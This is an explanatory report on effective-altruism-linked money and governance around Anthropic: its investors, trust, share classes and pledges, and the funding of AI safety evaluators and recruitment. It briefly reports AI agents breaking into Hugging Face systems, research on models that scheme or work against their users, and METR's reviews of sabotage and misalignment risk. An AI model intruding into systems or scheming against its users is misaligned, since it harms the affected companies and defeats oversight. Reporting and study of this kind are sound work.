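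OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out because the staff and Microsoft could take the company's value elsewhere. Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He had already invested in Anthropic, which also had such a scheme.

### Anthropic's first investors

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker now called Macroscopic Ventures, also invested. In April 2022 Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million, of which about $500 million came from him and his companies. Anthropic therefore got most of its early money from people close to effective altruism, before large technology companies invested.

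Their stakes had very different fates:

- Tallinn seems to have kept at least some of his. The June 2026 report *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* named him among the early investors who could gain from a listing.
- Moskovitz moved shares reportedly worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. He no longer stands to gain personally from those shares, but causes he supports still do.
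- Bankman-Fried's stake went to the managers of the bankrupt FTX, who sold it in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts it at roughly 8% of the company and the proceeds at $884 million. That sum covers only the first sale, of about two-thirds of the shares, and the rest brought in about $450 million more.

The managers sold far too early, as it turned out. Even if later share issues had cut the stake from 8% to 2%, it would have been worth $30 billion when Anthropic listed. Bankman-Fried had little say in the company, because his shares carried no votes and Dario Amodei kept him off the board.

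Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance and had earlier headed MIRI, was on the board until May 2024. While he was a director, he helped decide which AI policy groups got money and also had a legal duty to an AI company.

### Husbands, wives and old friends

Anthropic founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan were interested in effective giving before effective altruism had a name. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that as doctoral students they shared a car to an academic event and talked about which charities could do the most good. Amodei later wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Jack Clark, another founder, and Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to MacAskill, have also signed it.

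Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, is the closest of these ties. For several years he helped direct the field's largest source of grants while she helped run Anthropic. He disclosed the marriage in his writing on AI. In January 2025 he joined the company, and according to Transformer he led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the dangers of its models. He holds options and stock units for about 264,500 shares, worth up to $22 million at the listing price before the cost of exercising the options, and her holding is about 900 times as large.

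A grantee who wanted to criticise Anthropic had to consider the marriage ties between funders and the company, which is one reason some critics think the movement is too close to AI companies to restrain them. These ties do not show that Karnofsky favoured Anthropic when he was a grantmaker.

### The dispute over Anthropic's distance from the movement

When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in March 2025, she said she was "not the expert", did not "identify with that terminology" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization".

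Many people in and around the movement thought these answers were evasive. They listed the pledges, investors, marriages and trust described below, and some quoted the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said both were "excited about effective altruism". Others thought it was unfair to bring up the website. Some also defended the answers, arguing that people change their minds and that an interviewee has good reason to be guarded with a journalist looking for hypocrisy.

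Some of these statements hold up better than others. Only Amodei knows what she identifies with, and a person could honestly drop the label after FTX. Her claim that she is no expert is much harder to accept, because she is married to a co-founder of two of the movement's main institutions. Whether Askell's answer holds up depends on what counts as a theme. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. They were still a tiny share of Anthropic's thousands of employees.

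Hiring may once have selected for these values more directly. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026), a hostile commentary, cites a former employee who recalled an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, and was unsure whether the job depended on it. Stock also reports that Dario Amodei denies any current affiliation with the movement.

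By then Anthropic had commercial and political reasons to distance itself from effective altruism, and these grew stronger when Trump administration officials began to attack the movement. Its leaders' descriptions of their own ties are therefore poor evidence, and investment records, job histories and the filing for the stock market listing are better.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Shareholders usually elect a company's directors and can remove them, so directors have good reason to put shareholders first. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that most of its directors would answer to the trust instead. The trust holds a special class of stock (Class T) that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic justifies this on the grounds that AI could harm people who never deal with the company and so cannot bargain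 with it.

Trustees serve one-year terms and may have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five, announced in 2023, after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) compares this to the way hospital directors choose theirs.

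All of the first five had some tie to effective altruism:

| Trustee | Time on the trust | Tie to the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | since 2023 | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to 2024 | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Heads Evidence Action, a charity GiveWell has long supported |
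| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Heads the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Richard Fontaine | since 2025 | Heads a think tank that has received Open Philanthropy grants |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Headed the Carnegie Endowment when Karnofsky was a visiting scholar there |
| Ben Bernanke | since July 2026 | None known |
| Christopher Stubbs | since October 2026 | None known |

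Zach Robinson was running Effective Ventures in the United States when he became one of the trustees who helped choose Anthropic's directors. Effective Ventures then announced in *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* that he would lead the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation. For about two years he led the centre while serving as a trustee.

Although its trustees choose their own successors, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has moved away from the effective altruism movement. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with policy work at the RAND Corporation, the research institute he heads, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Christiano left for a government job in 2024. The newer trustees are a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard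 astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, counted one vacancy in October. Shah is the only remaining trustee with a strong tie to the movement.

The trust's choice of directors also suggests that the effective altruism movement was not trying to control Anthropic through it. In 2024 and 2025, when Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees, they elected Jay Kreps, who ran a software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Neither was known as an effective altruist, and Kreps joined as Muehlhauser left.

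Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, which raises a different doubt about independence. Trustees cannot own shares in the company, but one who might later want a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

The trust's power also has limits. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the agreement that would set out the details is not public. The trust's directors first became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board. By early October one of the trust's four seats was empty again, so its directors held three of the six filled seats, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

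### What the listing changed

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes its finances and who controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. It describes several classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share |
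| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |

Outside shareholders cannot elect a single director without the support of the founders or the trust. The trust elects most of the board, and the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on the remaining seats. Tallinn and other early investors may be very rich, but their shares give them little control.

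The founders do not control the trust's seats on their own. But Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger close to the rationalist community, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. In a crisis like OpenAI's, employees could again decide the outcome, this time partly through formal votes. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". No AI safety researcher has sat on it since Christiano left, which supports that description.

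Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. According to Anthropic (2026), buyers purchased a total of 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day but had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

### How much the founders have pledged

The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Early in 2026 Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company, then worth $380 billion. The pledges would have come to:

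7 × 1.8% × $380 billion × 80% ≈ $38 billion

At the listing value of $1.5 trillion, the same percentages give about $151 billion. But the founders don't own that much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, takes their holdings from the filing: between 232 million and 244 million shares each, and about 1.69 billion together. At $83 a share:

1.69 billion × $83 × 80% ≈ $112 billion

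A value of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, so each founder owns about 1.3%. This is lower than the Forbes estimate of 1.8%, partly because new shares diluted earlier owners. A funding round in May, for example, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which diluted them by about 7%. That round and the listing are too small to explain the whole gap, so the Forbes estimate was probably too high.

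Even the $112 billion figure is uncertain, mainly because the share price changes. The pledges were worth about $150 billion when trading opened and $118 billion at the close two trading days later, on 23 November. The holdings also include some options that the founders must pay to exercise, but these are only about 1% of the total.

The calculation also leaves out Benjamin Mann, whom people often call an eighth founder. In 2019 he published a blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". The filing does not count him as a co-founder or disclose his stake.

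The pledges are worth more than 20 times everything that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. Besides these pledges, about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, up to three for one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate of $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Some of the staff's money may go to groups that check Anthropic's own models. The company's political spending is separate from these funds.

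### Why the pledges may not bind

The filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. It leaves the amounts, timing and recipients open. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity that has relied on it, but these pledges don't name a charity that could sue.

A founder could also fulfil the pledge and do little good for years. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that money paid into a donor-advised fund would count. Such a fund gives the donor an immediate tax deduction but has no deadline for paying the money out. The pledge also does not limit the founders to causes that effective altruists favour. Dario Amodei has mostly presented the pledge as a response to the concentration of wealth that AI may cause.

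OpenAI's early backers announced $1 billion but gave about $130 million, which is a bad sign for the pledges made by Anthropic's employees. Transformer quotes David Callahan, who edits a publication about philanthropy, as saying that the very rich tend to give modestly at first. Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, warns that people's values change over time. But the philosopher Leif Wenar, also a critic of the movement, expects Anthropic's employees to mostly honour their pledges, and Callahan thinks they will eventually follow through.

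The founders have less reason than most to keep their shares, because each can give away 98% of them without losing a say in how the Class F share votes. Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the listing price, into donor-advised funds. This is only about 2% of what he has left.

Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders must wait up to a year after the listing, though some of their shares may become available after about six months.

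## Research institutes and the bodies that check AI companies

Some of this network's money goes to institutes that study AI and to evaluators, which are outside bodies that test AI companies' models or review their safety claims. The oldest institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started when very few donors would pay for work on advanced AI, so one donor could decide whether a whole line of research went ahead. Evaluators raise a further worry because the public relies on them to judge companies in which some of the same donors own shares.

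### The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI

Bostrom opened FHI with money from James Martin, a writer on computing who had endowed a school at Oxford to study the century's big problems. FHI's researchers wrote *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, and coined much of the vocabulary of existential risk. They also helped run the survey of 352 AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered FHI up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it on condition that FHI found good people to hire. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI was part of, stopped it from hiring or raising money. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

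Oxford has said little about its reasons. In its closing statement, FHI complained of "administrative headwinds". Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, wrote in FHI's final report that the institute had put too little effort into its relations with the faculty. Some people blamed the collapse of FTX, or a racist email from 1996 for which Bostrom apologised in January 2023. Either may have made a rescue less likely, but the freeze began well before the collapse and the apology.

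MIRI was never part of a university, and for most of its history it worked on theoretical research called agent foundations. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about this research. It gave $3.75 million more in 2017, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Open Philanthropy gave another $7.7 million in 2020.

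MIRI kept to its own subject throughout and had the money to do so. In 2021, two cryptocurrency donors gave it a total of about $20 million. Its leaders later gave up most of the research because they no longer expected it to succeed in time. MIRI now mainly campaigns for an international halt to developing superhuman AI.

### How a grant becomes a research agenda

Researchers who depend on a single donor have less freedom to choose their topics. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy set aside about $40 million for technical safety research and invited proposals, listing 21 research directions it wanted to fund. Applicants could still reach any conclusion, but they had a good reason to choose one of those topics.

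The same circle of donors also pays for training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers. Newcomers tend to learn the methods their mentors already use, and some later apply for grants of their own, which spreads the donors' choice of research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how this may have happened with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blames "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

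Hendrycks has a stake in this, since he advises Anthropic's competitor xAI and runs an institute that seeks money from the same donors. Interpretability also attracts students partly because they can do experiments on small models that a university can afford. The donors probably made the field grow faster than it otherwise would have, but that is a weaker claim than his.

Projects that donors refuse are harder to count. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, describes one such project, Coordinal Research, which asked Coefficient for $1 million and got nothing. Its founder described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Meanwhile, AI companies released tools similar to those Coordinal was building, so Coefficient may have judged correctly that the project would not last.

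### Six institutes and evaluators

| Body | Founders | Main funders | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Allan Dafoe, inside FHI | Coefficient Giving | Research on AI regulation and computing power; fellowships |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang | Coefficient Giving | The 2023 public statement on extinction risk from AI; benchmarks |
| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and Bill Zito | Coefficient Giving | "AI control": ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users |
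| METR | Beth Barnes | The Audacious Project, foundations and individuals | Tests of how long a task AI agents can complete; reviews of companies' risk reports |
| Epoch AI | Jaime Sevilla and colleagues | Coefficient Giving; companies that commission work | Data on AI progress; the FrontierMath benchmark |
| SaferAI | Siméon Campos | Jaan Tallinn | Ratings of companies' safety practices |

Coefficient also supports the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions.

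This income can vary widely from year to year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's tax filings show revenue of $10 million for 2023 and $22,060 for 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may only reflect when a grant began, because American charities often record a multi-year grant as income in its first year.

Redwood has since received $36 million from Coefficient, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other group after OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood therefore investigated OpenAI with money that came mainly from Moskovitz, an early investor in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

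SaferAI is in a similar position with its donor Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round. It rates twelve companies on 65 criteria, and Anthropic consistently comes first. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on the method. But SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The falling scores are some evidence against favouritism, though they can't show whether a rater with other donors would have put a different company first.

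METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has gone furthest to avoid such ties. It began in 2022 as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, with about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Its first large grant as an independent organization, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes RAND's parallel work on the misuse of AI. METR now lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters.

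The separation is not complete. METR's list also includes Longview's pooled funds and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are mostly Tallinn's money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) adds $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND tacitly intended the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

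A much larger figure for Coefficient's grants to evaluators, $336 million, circulated in June 2026, but it is not a usable measure of what evaluators received. It comes from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which gives it as the total of Coefficient's grants to AI safety research since 2017. The article later gives the same figure as Coefficient's total for every cause since 2011, which is about a fifteenth of the true amount. The figure is probably an old total for the whole field, since it is close to the $330 million that Campos and Schiff report for all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants up to 2023.

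### Who may give money to an evaluator

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that the big AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. On LessWrong, Karnofsky raised the difficulty that many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

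*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the movement's forum, raises the same worry about what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of its overseers. The donors' choice of whom to fund would be enough to influence the overseers, without anyone giving an order.

Evaluators' written rules on funding differ a good deal. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that it was usually stricter in practice. Its published rule now bars donations from any employee of a frontier AI company and gifts that others make at an employee's direction.

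This blocks the most obvious way for Anthropic money to reach METR, but two others remain. METR accepts money through the fund of Tallinn, who is an investor in Anthropic, not an employee. An Anthropic employee could also give to a pooled fund such as Longview's, whose staff could then choose METR without the employee having directed the gift. About half of Anthropic's staff are pledging shares to charity, so pooled funds could soon matter more than direct donations.

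The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after he left OpenAI, has accepted gifts from current and former employees of AI companies as long as they were not executives. Brundage argues that these people know what happens inside the companies and want more accountability. That may be true, but they still have an interest in the share price.

Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from the companies' employees. MIRI is unlikely to receive such donations, because it wants to stop the work that makes those employees rich.

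Barnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who could otherwise work at the AI companies, and that it can hire only as many as its fundraising allows. Turning away donors under a strict rule therefore makes it harder for METR to match the companies' salaries.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch's acceptance of company money caused a public row in January 2025. In November 2024 it had released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard maths problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. Epoch kept nearly all of them secret so that AI companies could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%.

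Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper saying that OpenAI had supported the work. A post on LessWrong drew attention to the note, and many of the mathematicians turned out not to have known about OpenAI's support. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had stopped it from naming OpenAI until about the time of the o3 announcement, and he said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors.

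Critics thought that OpenAI had, in effect, seen the test questions in advance. Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding the solutions to 50 of them as a check. The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and used less computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had also changed.

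Keeping OpenAI's funding secret did more damage than the funding itself. A company that wants a hard test has a legitimate reason to pay for one, and other researchers can take the funding into account if they know about it. Because they weren't told, contributors could not make an informed choice about whether to work for OpenAI, and readers of the December result did not know that the company owned the test it had done well on.

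### The distance from universities

Critics think AI safety research has lost something by developing mostly outside academia. Many of its researchers publish first on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where the readers who comment are often their colleagues, friends or former housemates. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers why they avoided the usual academic venues. One answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

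Transformer reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability ignore existing work and "reinvent" its methods. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language, relied on striking anecdotes, and often had no controls to rule out simpler explanations. Summerfield and colleagues think scheming deserves study, but they see a similar danger in research by a small, close-knit group who already expect AI to go wrong.

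In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for evidence of independent checking in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded them all himself. The pilot also has no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, so it can't show that distance from universities causes the lack of checking.

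Defenders of the field reply that academic review is too slow and not very good. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Overworked machine learning reviewers increasingly use chatbots to do the reviewing, and most researchers in the discipline already read papers online before reviewers have approved them. Universities also can't afford to train the largest models, and for years most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", in Krueger's words.

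Much of this is a convincing defence of publishing quickly, but it is a weaker reason for having one's work checked only by friends, since a sceptical stranger can also review it quickly. Researchers outside universities can also use good methods. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had actually made them 19% slower. METR published the result itself, though AI companies would not have welcomed it.

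Open Philanthropy, the field's main donor, has also funded university research. It gave about $5.6 million in 2016 to help Stuart Russell start a centre for AI safety at Berkeley, and later co-funded a research programme with the US National Science Foundation. Oxford University closed FHI even though the institute had funding.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models. They are a good test of whether an evaluator can criticise a company to which it has many social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient. Karnofsky co-wrote the first report METR reviewed, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with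 three others.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a very low risk of taking harmful actions on their own. But METR (2026) later found weaknesses in the reasoning of Anthropic's next sabotage report, and Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR also wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI systems taking over research.

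Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Its case relied on a chain of claims, including that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities and that the company would probably catch or limit dangerous behaviour. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

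METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples left out of the public version, which suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks.

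METR can criticise Anthropic publicly on a subject that matters to the company, and it did so in a review published less than a week before Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing became public. But in that review and the two it published the next month, METR also accepted that the danger was limited for now. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and Anthropic wants to release it.

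The arrangement has since changed. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who will get Anthropic equipment and office space. Dario Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

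Gyges thinks that comparison is close to a lie. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR has only about 35 employees and accepts free use of the companies' models, which is very valuable, for its research. Gyges is right about the lack of legal power. The free use is a weaker objection, because METR needs it to run its tests and can't pay salaries with it, though losing it would hurt METR. METR never called itself an auditor, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* denies that METR meant to claim "meaningful oversight".

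The first results of the new access came on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal and listed what it could not discuss.

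Deeper access has probably made METR better informed and its conclusions harder for others to check. Readers could check much of the October criticism against Anthropic's public report, but in November they had to take much more on trust. This makes the friendships between people at the two organisations more important.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is further from the movement's social circle, but Anthropic pays it, and Accenture sells services that use Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said money from a common pool or from governments would be better.

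## How people are recruited and kept in touch

Many of the people who now fund, staff or check AI companies have known one another for years, because they entered the field by the same few routes. A common route starts with a university group, followed by career advice, a paid fellowship, a conference and then a job at an institute or an AI company, though many people skip steps. Members call this work field-building, which the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety "as an intellectual community".

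The argument for spending money on recruitment is that a researcher who gives up research to bring in two equally good people replaces one research career with two. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument". But if everyone acted on it, nobody would be left to do the research.

### University groups

In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) describes first encountering the movement while working on a farm, when Zachary Robinson, now head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, came to speak at a nearby college. Robinson retold a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" most effective altruists count as the start of their tradition. Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it means muddy clothes. Singer argues that people who can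 cheaply save a stranger abroad have the same duty. Levov and some friends raised objections to the argument, but it continued to bother Levov, who attended an EA Global conference in New York in October 2025.

Singer's argument has nothing to do with AI, and people who join because of it may encounter concerns about AI only later. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP in a report carried by eNCA that he at first found the movement's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but later changed his mind. Some students get involved in AI safety without first being drawn in by charity, because many universities now have separate AI safety groups.

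Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism pay for much of this work. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, offered student organisers up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses.

Even so, student groups are probably not the usual way people join. In the movement's 2024 survey, respondents had first got involved at an average age of nearly 27, and only 9.4% were undergraduates, down from 17.7% in 2020. Some organisers also worry that newcomers can leave the groups convinced that AI is dangerous without being able to explain why or having heard a strong argument against it.

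### Career advice and fellowships

80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical career, offers a website, a podcast, a job board and private calls with an adviser, all free. Most of its money has come from Coefficient. Its advisers speak to more than a thousand people a year. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of human-level AI go well, so people who are undecided about what to do in life now get advice that leans heavily towards AI.

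The job board also lists some positions at AI companies. In 2024 a member of LessWrong's staff asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, but it kept listing the ones in safety and security. The organisation has mostly judged its success by asking users whether its advice changed their plans. This method relies on users knowing what they would otherwise have done.

The next step is training. BlueDot Impact runs short online courses, and MATS pays newcomers to do research under a mentor for a few months. Other fellowships place people in government. Coefficient has been a major funder of both BlueDot and MATS.

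The EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a machine-compiled wiki no more reliable than the studies it draws on, reports that 37% of the people in BlueDot's 2022 cohort went on to work full-time in AI safety. BlueDot put the share before the course at about 5%. The wiki estimates the cost per career change at $5,000 to $40,000, with MATS near the top of that range. MATS reports that about 80% of its earlier fellows now work in the field.

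These figures are better evidence of where people ended up than of what effect the courses had. People who apply for a course in AI alignment are already interested in the subject, and the organisers pick the keenest applicants. A better test would compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, but none of these figures comes from such a comparison.

The fellowships do matter for who gets into the field, simply because it is so small. The wiki puts it at about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, 600 of them technical, which is well below the "few thousand" researchers in the movement's own introduction. The two probably count different things. If technical jobs grow by 21% a year and the others by 30%, as the wiki has it, the field gains:

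600 × 21% + 500 × 30% = 126 + 150 = 276 jobs a year

A single MATS cohort has had around 100 people, so the mentors and staff who choose the fellows also have considerable influence over who fills the field's new research jobs.

### EA Global

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Global, the movement's main conference, and decides who can attend. In 2026 the conference took place in San Francisco, London and New York. According to *EA Global 2026 applications now open*, one application covered the whole year, people who could not afford to come could ask for limited financial help, and rejected applicants could apply again.

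Newcomers can start with the regional EAGx events. Local organisers choose the programme and guests, and the Centre for Effective Altruism provides funding, according to its *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*. The Centre's *Upcoming conferences* listed three EAGx events in under three weeks at the end of 2025, in Australasia, Amsterdam and India. The page also offered a monthly newsletter with 60,000 subscribers.

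An EA Global conference typically draws around a thousand people or more. Tickets cover only part of the cost, and Coefficient has long paid for much of the rest. Many attendees spend more time in short private meetings, arranged through an app, than at talks. A student can meet a grantmaker and a possible employer in the same afternoon.

AI companies' staff also attend the conferences. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for the San Francisco conference in February 2026, according to Transformer. The four rival companies in its count had fewer than 15 people registered between them, although together they employ far more people than Anthropic does.

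Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Even if it had only half that many in February, little more than 1% of its staff had registered. The recruiters are more significant than that share, because they suggest that Anthropic thought this was a good place to hire.

### Where the path ends

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Some people have also joined the company from funders. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes almost seven years at the funder, much of it on a team that investigated the beliefs behind its AI grants. An early summary of those beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Carlsmith came to lead that team, then left to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.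 Communications staff at both organisations saw the announcement before Carlsmith published it. A move like this gives the company someone who knows the main funder's reasoning and staff.

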